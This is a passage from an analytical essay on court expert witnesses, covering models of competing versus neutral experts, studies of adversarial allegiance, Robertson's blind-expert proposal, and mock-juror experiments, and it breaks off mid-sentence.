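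Hearing competing sources is not always better than hearing one, though. A very sceptical decision-maker could listen to the first source alone and ignore any claim below 1. If the true number were −0.1, the source would gain 0.9 from a favourable decision but lose 1.21 (the square of 1.1) by claiming 1, so it would not lie. If the number were positive, the source would gain more than it lost by making the claim. The decision-maker would then get every case right, but to choose that threshold she must know how biased the source is and how much it loses by lying. Jurors rarely know either of these things about an expert they have just met.

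These models suggest that a court should deter exaggeration before it relies on competition between experts. In *Competition in the Courtroom*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2009) found some support for this in the laboratory, where competing experts brought weaker subjects up to the level of stronger ones only when there was a further condition, such as a penalty for lying. Concurrent evidence may also deter exaggeration, because an expert who exaggerates does so in front of a colleague who can correct her at once. But deterrents like this, and stricter ethical duties, do nothing about an expert who sincerely believes her client's view.

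### Evidence that each side pays for and selects

The parties in these models already know the truth. *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) models parties who must pay for statistical evidence and can then choose how much of it to show a jury. The jury naively treats the selected evidence as a random sample.

Suppose a case depends on how often a type of water pipe fails within twenty years, and the true rate is 30%. The claimant inspects 100 pipes and reports only the 30 that failed. The water company inspects another 100 and reports only the 70 that survived. The jurors see 30 failures against 70 survivals and infer a rate of 30%. Both reports are misleading, but the omissions cancel out. If the claimant can afford to inspect only 20 pipes, he reports 6 failures against the company's 70 survivals, and the inferred rate falls to 6/76, or about 8%.

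So the result depends on both sides inspecting similar numbers. In the model they have a reason to. If *p* is the true rate and the two sides inspect *n*₁ and *n*₂ pipes, the jury's estimate is about

*pn*₁ / (*pn*₁ + (1 − *p*)*n*₂).

One more inspection by the claimant raises this estimate in proportion to *n*₂, and one more by the company lowers it in proportion to *n*₁. The multiplier is the same for both. Each side keeps inspecting until inspecting another pipe would cost more than it gains. If the stakes and the price per pipe are the same for both, they stop at the same number, even though the claimant finds useful pipes less often. If the claimant pays five times as much per pipe, he will inspect a fifth as many as the company, and the estimate will again be about 8%.

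Froeb and Kobayashi found that competition can also correct for a jury's prejudice. If the jurors start out as if they had already seen 20 failures, the claimant has less reason to pay for evidence. With stakes that would otherwise lead each side to inspect 100 pipes, he stops after reporting 10 failures, while the company still reports 70 survivals. The jurors count 30 failures out of 100 and again get the right answer.

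This correction depends on the kind of prejudice. Botelho describes a reply by Farmer and Pecorino (2000), who assumed that bias multiplies the weight of one side's evidence. Suppose the jurors count every failure twice. Both sides still inspect equal numbers, but the jurors treat 30 failures and 70 survivals as 60 and 70, so they infer a failure rate of 46% rather than 30%. Neither side has a reason to do anything that would lower that rate. Farmer and Pecorino concluded that a contest can make the initial bias worse.

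Jurors can verify the pipes they hear about, but they can't tell whether others were left out. Telling them how many pipes each side inspected would solve this problem, since 6 failures out of 20 is also 30%. Jurors would also learn a good deal from knowing how many experts a lawyer consulted before finding the one who testified. A neutral expert who inspected 100 pipes and reported every result would give the jury the right rate for half the price of two competing experts.

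### Who will look for the evidence

But a neutral expert may have little reason to inspect 100 pipes. This is the concern behind *Advocates*, a 1999 article by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole. According to *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (2021), Dewatripont and Tirole ask whether a decision-maker should leave information gathering to people who favour one outcome, or whom she can reward for arguing for it.

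The argument assumes that an investigator's reward depends on the decision, because nobody can measure how hard she searched. Suppose there may be evidence for each of two opposing changes to the status quo, and a search for either kind succeeds 40% of the time. If both searches succeed, the findings cancel out and nothing changes. A single investigator who earns a bonus whenever her findings bring about a change has a 40% chance of earning it after one search. A second search, for the opposing evidence, adds only 8 percentage points, raising her chance to 48% (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), because it may cancel out what she found in the first. If each search is instead given to a separate advocate, who earns the bonus only if his own side wins, his search raises his chance from zero to 24% (0.4 × 0.6). The single investigator would therefore need a bonus three times as large as an advocate's to have the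 same incentive to make her second search.

Courts do not pay neutral experts by result, so the argument does not carry over directly. If a judge could see how thoroughly an expert had worked, she could pay for thoroughness and would not need advocates. Often she cannot see this, and an expert on a fixed fee may lose little by stopping early. The parties have a strong reason to keep looking for evidence because they win or lose by the decision.

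Vaccari summarises a different case for rivals, which Hyun Song Shin made in 1998. Shin compared hearing from two rival parties, who may have evidence, with having the decision-maker investigate for herself. He assumed that she was, on average, as well informed as the parties, and that they could hide evidence but not falsify it. Shin found that the two biased sources were always better than the one unbiased inquiry.

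Much of the advantage of competing experts comes from what the judge can infer when a party offers no proof. Suppose the cracks in the factory floor are equally likely to come from the flood or from age. The company has an 80% chance of finding proof of the true cause and the owner has a 40% chance, but the company will reveal only proof of age and the owner only proof of flood damage. If neither produces any proof, the flood is the more likely cause, because the company would probably have found and shown proof of age. A judge who rules against the company unless it proves age will be right in every flood case and in 80% of the age cases, or 90% overall. A neutral expert who has a 60% chance of finding the cause, the average of the parties' chances, and otherwise guesses will be right 80% of the time.

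The gain in this example depends on placing the burden of proof on the better-informed party, and it disappears if the parties are equally likely to find proof. The law normally puts the burden on the claimant, regardless of who knows more. If the judge ruled against the owner whenever he had no proof, she would be right in every age case but only 40% of the flood cases, or 70% overall, which is less accurate than the neutral expert.

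Shin also warned that his result might not hold if the parties could misreport their evidence. Vaccari confirmed this by showing that, when parties can misreport, a decision-maker does better by conducting their own inquiry than by listening to two rivals, provided the inquiry is precise enough and likely enough to succeed. This conclusion is fairly modest, since an almost perfect neutral expert should do better than any alternative.

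Even if a neutral expert would improve the decision, the improvement may not justify the cost. *Optimal Resort to Court-Appointed Experts* (Lambert and Oytana, 2019) models a judge who can investigate a case herself, appoint an expert, or combine the two. The expert cares about his reputation and about finding the truth. The judge appoints him if she values the expected improvement over her own answer more than the cost she bears. Appointment is more likely in a complex case, where the judge achieves less alone and the expert tries harder.

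The best choice for the judge differs from the best choice for society because other people bear part of the burden, including delays to other cases. In the model, she also has a reason to leave the work to the expert. She generally does too little herself and may appoint experts too often, so Lambert and Oytana suggest limiting appointments in proportion to the complexity of the case. Their advice seems better suited to courts that appoint experts routinely than to American federal courts, but it does support the English practice of asking whether the evidence is worth its price.

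### Adding rivals to a neutral

Under Rule 706, a judge can have both kinds of expert, and an English judge can allow a second expert after a joint report. Some simple arithmetic shows when this should help. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a neutral expert is right with probability *p*. If she is wrong, rival experts expose the mistake with probability *d*. If she is right, they talk the judge out of the correct answer with probability *f*. The judge is then right with probability

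*p* + (1 − *p*)*d* − *pf*.

The table uses invented values to show how the result changes.

| Neutral is right (*p*) | Rivals expose an error (*d*) | Rivals defeat a right answer (*f*) | Accuracy with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.64 |

In the first row, the rivals raise accuracy from 0.85 to about 0.88. In the second row they lower it, although they are just as good as before, because a more accurate neutral expert makes fewer errors for them to expose and gives more correct answers for them to defeat. Rivals help only if *d*/*f* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). If the neutral is right 85% of the time, they must be nearly six times as likely to expose a given error as to defeat a given correct answer.

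The last row describes a judge who cannot tell good criticism from bad and accepts both equally often. For her, rival experts do harm whenever the neutral expert is right more than half the time. This supports Hand's proposal for a neutral adviser, but only for judges like her.

### Goldman's cues and Brewer's objection

Philosophers have also asked whether a lay person can tell good criticism from bad. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes two ways to choose between conflicting experts, which are to assess the issue directly or to assess the people testifying. The first is unpromising, for the reason Hand gave. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, therefore concentrates on the second and describes five kinds of evidence that a lay person might use.

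Scott Brewer examined several of the same cues in 1998 and doubted that a lay judge could justifiably rely on them. He thinks a court owes the parties a decision reached by sound reasoning, so picking the right expert by luck is not enough.

Goldman's first cue is the experts' arguments. A lay person may not understand them, but she can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other keeps changing the subject. Brewer's worry applies strongly here, because the better debater may just have had more practice. But a lay person can still recognize some failures. If the company's engineer asks why there is a gap under only one corner of the floor and the owner's engineer has no answer, the judge has some reason to doubt the owner's case, even if she could not have thought of the question herself.

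The number of experts on each side is weaker evidence of which side is right than it appears. Suppose two experts disagree with a third, and each is right 70% of the time. If all three reached their opinions independently, the pair is right with probability 0.7. If the second member of the pair only repeats the first, the probability is 0.5. Goldman argues that followers who would believe their leader whatever the truth was add no weight to the leader's opinion. In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2006) agrees that counting experts is often a bad idea but rejects the general principle behind Goldman's argument. In a trial the lawyers decide how many experts appear, so even independent opinions may be a poor sample of the profession.

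Judging experts by their credentials or by other experts' opinions leads to the regress that Brewer stresses, because it takes some expertise to know which qualifications matter and whose recommendation to trust. In *Wells*, Judge Shoob heard from many well-qualified people but gave too little weight to the one whose field mattered most. This approach works better when the judge can ask a body that both sides already accept, such as a professional society, to name suitable experts. The judge still has to trust the society but doesn't have to rank the experts.

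Lay people have more experience with interests and biases, since they judge other people's motives all the time. Considering motives can help a judge choose between a paid expert and an unpaid one, but it helps less in the ordinary contest, where each side pays its own expert and the judge has similar grounds for suspecting both. Appointing a neutral expert removes the most obvious financial motive, but that expert may still belong to one school of thought in a divided field.

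Track records come closest to answering Brewer. Goldman points out that anybody may later be able to check a claim that only specialists can assess today. Most people cannot calculate the date of an eclipse, but they can see whether one happens on the predicted day. If an astronomer keeps getting the dates right, even people who know no astronomy have a good reason to trust her next prediction. If engineers often predicted what lay under a floor before somebody dug it up, a judge could compare their records in the same way.

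Courts seldom have such records. Many experts testify about the cause of a single past event that nobody can observe again, and a verdict in their favour does not show that they were right. In *Wells*, for example, no later event could have settled what caused the child's birth defects. Brewer's objection to this cue therefore holds for many actual trials, but it is mostly an objection to how little people record.

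Brewer proposed giving the decision to someone with both legal authority and scientific training. Such a judge would not need cues in her own field, but she would still need them outside it. An epidemiologist would have been well placed to decide *Wells*, but would be a lay person in the engineers' dispute about the floor.

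## Whether experts lean towards the side that hires them

Adversarial allegiance, experts' tendency to favour the side that hired them, is easy to find in court records. In 2008 the psychologist Daniel Murrie and his colleagues compared the scores that opposing experts gave on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) in 23 Texas trials over whether to confine sex offenders who had served their sentences. Clinicians use the PCL-R to rate traits such as lack of remorse, for a total between 0 and 40. *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024) reports that the prosecution's experts gave higher scores than the defence's, by slightly more than one standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread.

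These trials cannot show that being hired changed anybody's mind. Suppose half of all clinicians would give an offender 24 points and the other half 30. If prosecutors hire only the severe scorers and defence lawyers only the lenient ones, the records will show a gap of six points, even though being hired changed nobody's score. If an experimenter assigns clinicians to sides at random, each side will have about the same number of severe scorers. Both sides should then average about 27, and any gap too large to be chance must come from the assignment.

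### The experiment with 108 clinicians

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, ran an experiment that deceived working clinicians to test whether experts lean towards the side that hires them. They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists two days of free training in two scales, the PCL-R and the Static-99R, if they agreed to return and score case files for pay. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 118 clinicians from 15 states took the training and 108 returned three weeks later.

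A retired lawyer told half of the clinicians that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. He talked for about 15 minutes and made remarks typical of a lawyer on that side, for example that not every sex offender is likely to offend again. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* reports that he also hinted at more paid work. The clinicians, who earned $400, then scored the same three offenders from real records, and some scored a fourth. Only four people guessed that the legal case was invented.

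On the PCL-R, the prosecution group scored the three main offenders about three points higher on average than the defence group did, with gaps of 0.55 to 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random clinician from the prosecution group would give a higher score than a random clinician from the defence group 65% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the assignment had no effect.

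Murrie and colleagues also paired every prosecution clinician with every defence clinician, as a trial might. In 29% of the pairs, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher. Marcus Boccaccini, one of the researchers, told Pacific Standard that normal variation would produce such a gap in fewer than 3% of pairs. That comparison probably overstates the effect of hiring. A three-point gap and the reported effect sizes imply that scores from clinicians on the same side had a standard deviation of a little over four points. With that much variation, about 16% of pairs would show a gap that large in the prosecution's favour even if hiring had no effect. So hiring may account for only about half of these large gaps.

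The Static-99R mostly scores recorded facts, such as an offender's age and earlier convictions, so it leaves less to judgement. The prosecution group scored higher here too, but only by 0.14 to 0.42 standard deviations, and Short reports that these differences were not statistically significant. A structured scale may therefore limit allegiance, but an expert still has to interpret the score, for instance by choosing which group of offenders to compare it with. Caroline Chevalier and her colleagues surveyed 109 evaluators about this step. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* reports a link between the evaluators' practices and the side that usually hired them. Chevalier did not assign evaluators to sides, so selection could explain the link.

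The experiment may understate how far experts lean in real cases, where they spend far longer with the lawyers and often see different files. But the clinicians never had to defend their scores under cross-examination, and expecting to might have made some of them more careful.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* reports that not every clinician showed the bias, and that participants tended to think it affected others. Clinicians in public employment thought private practitioners were vulnerable, while older and younger clinicians suspected each other. The Australian judge Garry Downes thinks that party experts rarely slant their evidence. He may be right about deliberate slanting, but a judge is unlikely to notice a bias that the expert has not noticed.

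### Weaker and less regular effects in later studies

In 2016 Bradley McAuliff and Jeana Arter randomly assigned 100 specialists in witness suggestibility to the prosecution or the defence and asked them to review a police interview with a five-year-old. The specialists stressed points that helped their own side when the police had questioned the child reasonably well, but those on both sides concentrated on the faults when the questions were badly leading. The hiring side did not significantly change their ratings of the child's accuracy or the interview's quality in either case. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, whose title seems to reverse the finding, quotes McAuliff and Arter's warning that most real interviews are neither very good nor very bad. Allegiance might therefore be common in practice, even though gross errors override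 it.

Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 German psychologists and psychology students an ambiguous allegation of child abuse. They randomly told each participant that the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court had hired them. On a scale from 0 to 100, the defence group rated the allegation's credibility at about 20 on average, the victim's group at 27 and the court group at 28. These differences narrowly missed statistical significance. The defence group did give slightly more weight to evidence against the allegation than the victim's group did. Two earlier teams had used the same materials to try to induce allegiance to the hiring side, and only one succeeded.

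Researchers have had little success in reducing the effect. Otzipka and Volbert had half their participants fill in a table comparing every piece of evidence with three rival explanations, but this made no significant difference. Short tried reminding people of an expert's duty to be fair and objective, the kind of duty English and Australian courts rely on, and this did not help either. But her participants were students, and with only 38 of them she could have detected only a large improvement. They had also read a lawyer's emails and an expert's finished report, so one-sided argument may have influenced them more than belonging to a team.

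Perillo, Perillo and colleagues (2021) tested concurrent evidence in *Testing the waters*. Clinicians and advanced students assessed whether a fictional defendant was criminally responsible, and some of them wrote a joint report before testifying. Prosecution experts rated the defendant 1.87 standard deviations more responsible than defence experts did, and the joint procedure did not remove the gap. This gap is more than twice the largest one in Murrie's experiment. However, Perillo and colleagues had assigned participants to sides according to their existing attitudes, so the gap reflects those attitudes as well as any effect of being hired. Only 48 of the 93 people who began the study remained at the testimony stage.

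### How experts and lawyers find each other

Outside experiments, experts and lawyers choose each other. The legal scholar Christopher Robertson (2014), in *The Problem of Biased Experts, and Blinding as a Solution*, cites a study of doctors who often testified about brain injuries at birth. Only 21% came close to dividing their cases evenly between claimants and defendants. Michael Peart, a retired Irish appeal judge, has also asked why the same experts so often appear for only one side, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Expert witnesses' duty is to court, not parties paying them* (2021).

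Experts, as well as lawyers, influence which expert works for which side. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 American forensic psychologists whose requests they would accept in death penalty cases. Most of them, 140, would work for the prosecution, the defence or the court, and 42 would work for none of them. Another 18 would accept the defence, or the defence and the court, but not the prosecution. Nobody would refuse only the defence. The 18 supported capital punishment less than the 140 did, with average scores of 2.0 and 3.3 on a nine-point scale. A defence lawyer can therefore end up with a sympathetic expert without looking for one.

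Selection and the effect of being hired probably both contribute to the gap between opposing experts. Subtracting the gap in the experiment from the gap in the Texas trials would not show how much each contributes, because the offenders, the files and the contact with lawyers all differed.

### Robertson's blind expert

Robertson (2010), in *Blind Expertise*, proposed a procedure intended to deal with both. He had medical malpractice cases mainly in mind, but it would work much the same way for the flooded factory. The owner's lawyer tells an intermediary that he needs a structural engineer with certain qualifications, and supplies the case file and the fee. He can do this without telling the water company or the court. The intermediary picks a suitable engineer, perhaps at random from a list it has already vetted for competence, then pays her and passes on the file without revealing who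 asked. She confirms that she has all the information she needs and writes her report, which the intermediary sends to the lawyer.

If the report helps the owner, his lawyer may disclose it and call the engineer as a witness. She learns which side she is on only then, after she has put her main opinion in writing. If the report doesn't help him, the lawyer can discard it and either hire an expert in the usual way or settle. American law protects a lawyer's preparations for trial, so the company would normally never hear of the discarded report.

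To stop the lawyer from trying one blind expert after another, Robertson requires a party that uses a blind opinion to disclose every other blind opinion it obtained on the same question. The Civil Jury Project's *Blinded Experts* is stricter, allowing only one attempt and having the intermediary certify that there were no others.

The procedure takes the choice of expert away from the lawyer. While the engineer is forming her opinion, she also has no team to join and no client to please. Robertson thinks this would make the court's decisions more accurate than a court-appointed expert would. Some arithmetic shows how that could happen if both sides use the procedure. Suppose that any blind expert is wrong 5% of the time and that the experts' errors are independent. A single court-appointed expert of the same quality would mislead the court in 5% of cases. If each party asks for a blind opinion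 and discards it when it is unfavourable, these are the possible results:

| Who presents a blind expert? | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only the party that is right | 90.25% |
| Both parties, or neither | 9.5% |
| Only the party that is wrong | 0.25% |

The court would follow the wrong expert much less often, though in almost a tenth of cases the procedure would not help it decide. If the whole profession shares a mistake, as the arson investigators did, the experts' errors are not independent and the advantage disappears.

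The right to discard a report causes more trouble when only one side uses the procedure. If 1,000 claimants with bad claims each ask for a blind opinion, about 50 will get a favourable one by mistake. Those 50 can go to trial with an apparently impartial expert, and their juries won't hear about the other 950 reports. Robertson accepts this because lawyers probably wouldn't volunteer for a procedure that might force them to reveal evidence against their own clients.

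Blinding also does not control what goes into the file. The owner's lawyer could still tell the engineer to assume that the machinery stood in water for three days, and a one-sided file might let her guess who had sent it. Information can also bias an expert who has no paying client. Robertson describes research in which the same fingerprint examiner gave inconsistent opinions on the same task, depending on what he knew about the case. Once the engineer knows her side and starts preparing with its lawyers, her answers under questioning could start to favor that side even if her report does not.

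Laboratory experiments support Robertson's claim that jurors find blind experts more credible, but they do not show that blind experts are right more often. The claim that blind experts are more accurate still depends on argument. Murrie's experiment gives it some indirect support, because it found that knowing which side had hired them was enough to change the PCL-R scores experts gave.

### Biases a neutral expert may keep

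A neutral expert may be committed to one school of thought, as the judge in *Scott v Spanjer Bros* warned. Rufino, Boccaccini and colleagues (2012), in *When experts disagreed, who was correct?*, tested what independent experts would have said about 44 of the Texas offenders. Two raters who worked for neither side scored the PCL-R again from the files. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.95 with each other, but only 0.29 with the prosecution's experts and 0.14 with the defence's. The raters' scores were significantly higher than those of both sides' experts, rather than between them. Perhaps both sides had scored too low, or perhaps the raters made the same error because neither had interviewed the offenders; their agreement with each other is consistent with either explanation.

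Neal's survey gives some idea of how much self-selection might skew the pool of experts a court can appoint. Of the 206 psychologists she surveyed, 161 would accept a court's request in a death penalty case. Their average support for capital punishment was about 3.2 on the nine-point scale, only slightly above the 3.1 average for the whole sample. The pool could be more skewed in a field where neutral work pays badly or attracts people with a cause.

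An expert may also have an interest in protecting her profession. Robertson wrote in 2014 that fingerprint examiners had largely resisted measuring their error rates and insisted instead that their method was infallible. If a judge appointed one of them to say how reliable fingerprint evidence is, the examiner would have no stake in the verdict but would have a considerable interest in defending the method. A surgeon appointed to judge another surgeon's work is in a similar position. None of the experiments above measured how much such interests change an opinion.

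A neutral expert who wants more appointments has a reason to please whoever makes them. For a court-appointed expert that is the judge, who may have hinted at the result she prefers. A single joint expert usually needs both sides' lawyers to accept her next time, which could tempt her to choose a middle figure that neither will resent. Germany is a natural place to look for this problem because courts there routinely choose the expert. Jordan (2016), in *Begutachtungsmedizin in Deutschland am Beispiel Bayern*, surveyed medical and psychological experts in Bavaria, and 252 people replied. ZWP online, a German dental publication, describes the survey under the heading "Tendenzsignale", meaning hints about the result somebody wants. A survey can record whether experts receive such hints, but not whether their opinions change in response. Murrie's method could test that if someone claiming to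 be from the court met the clinicians, hinted at a preferred result, and promised future appointments to only half of them.

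## Experiments with jurors and other lay decision-makers

An expert's effect on a verdict depends on whether jurors notice any bias and whether they heed accurate testimony. Researchers study this by staging trials with volunteers as mock jurors. Every volunteer sees the same case except for one randomly assigned feature, such as who appointed the expert, and the researchers compare the verdicts.

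Most of these experiments measure how much an expert influences jurors, not whether the jurors reach accurate verdicts. Suppose 60% of mock jurors side with a court-appointed expert and only 45% side with a party expert who gives the same testimony. The appointment has made the expert more persuasive, but it has improved the verdicts only if she is right, and in an invented trial there is often no way to tell. A few researchers have used questions with a known answer, but mock-jury research as recent as December 2025 still concentrates on what makes an expert persuasive, such as her education or how satisfying her explanations are.

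### Do jurors defer to the court's expert?

Critics of Rule 706 feared that jurors would treat a court-appointed witness as infallible. Brekke, Enko and colleagues (1991), in *Of Juries and Court-Appointed Experts*, tested this on 686 registered voters, who watched a video re-enactment of a rape trial. Afterwards, 540 deliberated as jurors, while 146 were alternates who did not. In eight versions of the trial, either a party expert or a neutral one gave one-sided or balanced testimony about rape trauma syndrome, a pattern of reactions that some victims show, or about the polygraph (lie detector). A ninth version had no expert.

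The jurors gave the neutral expert no more weight than the party expert, and using a neutral expert did not lower their opinion of the judge's competence or the trial's fairness. However, the jurors who deliberated responded less to the content of the neutral expert's testimony.

Both findings can be true. Suppose a party expert persuades 20 jurors in 100 with a strong argument and 10 with a weak one, while a neutral expert persuades 15 with either. The two experts have the same influence on average, but the strength of the neutral expert's argument makes no difference to jurors. This helps a neutral expert with a weak argument and hurts one with a strong argument. Average verdicts would not reveal this kind of undue deference. The evidence for it is weaker than a sample of 540 jurors might suggest, because jurors who deliberate together influence each other, so their opinions are not independent.

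Cooper and Hall (2000), in *Reaction of mock jurors to testimony of a court appointed expert*, found that jurors deferred more openly to the court's expert. Their mock jurors heard a claim about an injury from a car accident, with a medical expert on each side. Some also heard a court-appointed medical expert, who agreed with either the claimant or the defendant. The claimant was always an individual, but the defendant was sometimes a company. Jurors who heard the court-appointed expert sided with that expert except when the expert favoured a company.

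Cooper and Hall discuss these results in terms of mental shortcuts, where people respond to simple cues instead of working through an argument. A court appointment could be one such cue, but the exception shows that people do not always follow it. The National Science Foundation (NSF, 1995), which funded research by the same team, had already reported that a court-appointed expert did not automatically influence jurors more than party experts did. Jurors also responded to other cues, relying more on an expert's credentials when the testimony used complex language and thinking less of highly paid experts, who they assumed testified often.

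The number of experts on each side could also explain much of the deference that Cooper and Hall found. Their court-appointed expert was a third witness, so whichever side that expert supported had two doctors against one. Replacing the court-appointed expert with a third expert hired by one of the parties would show how much of the influence came from the appointment.

### The same testimony from a hired and an appointed expert

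*Eyewitness Expert Testimony and Jury Decisionmaking* (Penrod and Cutler, 1989) describes an experiment that kept the expert's words constant. Penrod, Cutler and Hedy Dexter showed 290 students a videotaped robbery trial that depended mainly on one eyewitness. In half the versions, conditions for a correct identification were good: the robber wore no disguise and hid his weapon, the witness attended a line-up two days later, and the police gave her neutral instructions. In the other half, the robber wore a disguise and showed the weapon, the line-up took place after 14 days, and the police gave suggestive instructions.

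A psychologist then explained how such conditions affect memory. In one version the defence had hired him and the lawyers questioned him. In another the court had appointed him and the judge asked the questions. Both versions used the same footage of his answers. In a third version the prosecution called its own psychologist, who criticised the research but admitted under cross-examination that most of his colleagues disagreed with him. Some students heard no expert.

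The design separates two effects that the overall conviction rate would combine. An expert may make jurors doubt every eyewitness, which Penrod and Cutler call scepticism, and convictions then fall whatever the viewing conditions were. The expert may instead teach jurors what to look for, so that they trust a witness who saw the robber in good conditions more than one who did not. Penrod and Cutler call this second effect sensitization, and it is the only one of the two that is clearly an improvement.

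Some 57% of the students convicted without an expert, 42% with opposing experts, and 30% with the court-appointed expert. The court-appointed expert produced scepticism but no sensitization, while the opposing experts produced scepticism and the only statistically significant sensitization. The defence's psychologist gave the same testimony as the court's but caused no significant scepticism. Only about 48 students received each form of advice, so the difference between 42% and 30% could easily be due to chance, though the fall from 57% to 30% is hard to explain that way.

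Penrod and Cutler suggest that jurors weighed the defence's psychologist along with the other witnesses because lawyers examined him in the same way, but considered the judge's expert separately. Jurors may also have taken the appointment of an expert on eyewitness mistakes as a hint that the judge doubted this eyewitness. The judge's authority did not always influence jurors, though. When she instead read them a standard list of things to consider about an eyewitness, they became neither more sceptical nor more sensitive.

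The three experiments produced different results on how much influence a court appointment adds, partly because they made different comparisons. Brekke and colleagues, like Penrod and Cutler, compared a court-appointed expert with a party expert, while Cooper and Hall added a court-appointed expert to a trial that already had two party experts. The experts also had different tasks. A doctor who supports the claimant's account of an injury tells jurors whom to side with, whereas a psychologist who lists the causes of mistaken identification leaves jurors to apply the list to the case. Jurors who don't apply it carefully may be left with only a general doubt.

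Findings are more consistent on how jurors use the testimony. Both Brekke's voters and Penrod and Cutler's students paid less attention to details when the expert was neutral. In the robbery trial, this may be because only the judge asked questions. Rule 706 also allows lawyers to question the expert, and hostile questions might have made the students think harder about what the expert said.

### Learning to spot bad science, or doubting everyone

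Opposing experts did well in the robbery trial, but the students only had to connect the testimony to facts they could easily understand, such as a disguise or a delay. Judging whether an expert's research is sound is harder. In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court relied on opposing experts and cross-examination to protect jurors from weak science that gets past the judge.

Lora Levett and Margaret Kovera tested part of this assumption in 2008 with a written trial transcript, varying the quality of the research behind the defence expert's testimony. Some mock jurors read no reply from the prosecution, some read testimony from an ordinary opposing expert, and some read testimony from one who addressed the defence expert's methods. Jurors who read either kind of reply convicted more often, regardless of whether the defence expert's research was sound. In a summary of her research, Kovera concludes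 that an opposing expert seems to make jurors more sceptical of expert evidence without making them more sensitive to its quality.

An opposing expert who lowers jurors' trust in good research as much as in bad does not help them tell the two apart. The earlier arithmetic suggests that rival experts often do harm when jurors respond this way.

Kovera reports that experts do identify the flaws when a party asks them to testify against somebody whose research is poor. Jurors, however, make little use of the criticism. Cross-examination did not make jurors more sensitive to flawed methods either, in an experiment she published with Bradley McAuliff and another colleague in 1999. People who enjoy demanding thought seem to understand better than others why a study needs a control group (a comparison group that does not receive the treatment).

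In *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, Levett ran three studies to find out why opposing experts were an ineffective safeguard. She cites research suggesting that training can help people judge scientific quality. If so, a short lesson in research methods before the experts testify might help jurors more than another witness. The 2008 result may also depend on its format, because people reading a transcript cannot watch two experts respond to each other, as they would with concurrent evidence.

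### Blind experts: persuasion with a right answer in the background

Robertson's case for blind experts rests partly on their credibility with jurors. *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts* (Robertson and Yokum, 2012) tested this by showing an online video of a staged medical malpractice trial to a national sample of 275 mock jurors. Each side had a medical expert, and the researchers randomly varied whether the claimant's expert, the defendant's expert or neither was blind. Some jurors also heard the judge explain what blinding meant.

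When neither expert was blind, 46% of the jurors found negligence. A blind expert roughly doubled the odds of winning for the side that called her. Doubling the odds would raise the share of jurors who found negligence to about 63% if the claimant called the blind expert, and halving them would lower it to about 30% if the defendant did. Simulated damages rose or fell by more than $100,000. Robertson and Yokum think jurors had been hedging by awarding less when they were unsure, and that a blind expert for the claimant made them more certain. They conclude that it may be sensible for a party to use a blind expert even if the judge gives no special explanation.

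The researchers had written the case so that the care was negligent, which meant jurors who found negligence were right. The claimant's blind expert therefore made verdicts more accurate, and the defendant's made them less accurate by about the same amount. Blinding improves decisions only if the party that is right presents a blind expert more often than its opponent does.

The earlier example of blind experts who are wrong 5% of the time gives an idea of how large the improvement could be. If both sides used the procedure in many cases like this one, only the claimant would present a blind expert in 90.25% of them, and only the defendant in 0.25%. If jurors found negligence 46% of the time in the remaining cases, where both sides or neither have a blind expert, they would reach the right answer about 61% of the time overall. This is well above 46%, but far below the experts' 95% accuracy,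 because many jurors in the experiment were not persuaded even by a blind expert.

*Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses* (2016) extended the research to jurors who deliberated and to a criminal trial. Blinding greatly increased experts' credibility during deliberations, although other facts of the case and the jurors' cultural values also mattered. In the criminal trial, a blinded expert for the defence made acquittal more likely, but one for the prosecution had no similar effect. The burden of proof may explain the difference, since the defence only has to raise a reasonable doubt.

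The Civil Jury Project encourages lawyers to use blind experts and estimates that one is worth about $175,000 in a half-million-dollar case. That figure measures persuasion rather than accuracy, since a favourable blind report would be just as valuable to a lawyer if the expert had made a mistake.

### Maths problems and paid liars

Few experiments can check the decision-maker's answer against the truth. Penrod and Cutler describe one from 1980, in which Wells, Lindsay and Tousignant used recordings of 108 eyewitnesses. Earlier research had shown that some groups of these witnesses were right 33% of the time, others 50% and others 74%. Half the subjects also watched an expert, who advised them to consider the circumstances of the crime and not the witness's confidence. The advice made these subjects less likely to believe the eyewitnesses. It also seemed to make them slightly better at distinguishing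 good witnessing conditions from bad, but not to a statistically significant degree. More doubt is useful when most witnesses are wrong, as in the 33% group, but it can lead people to reject accurate testimony when most are right, as in the 74% group.

Boudreau and McCubbins, whose finding about penalties for lying came up earlier, made accuracy easy to measure by using maths problems. Their subjects had 60 seconds to choose between two answers to a question from the SAT, an American college admissions test. They gained 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for a blank. A control group worked alone. The other subjects first heard from two fellow participants whom the experimenters had chosen at random and shown the right answer.

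These two "experts" had opposite interests. One gained 50 cents for each subject who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for each who answered incorrectly, and the other's payoffs were the reverse. With 11 subjects, the usual number, each expert could win or lose up to $5.50. Everyone knew that the experts were opponents and that either could lie, but only the experts knew which of them wanted the subjects to succeed. The experimenters chose a new pair for each problem so that neither expert could build a reputation.

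In the plainest version, each expert simply recommended an answer. Other versions added one of three things:

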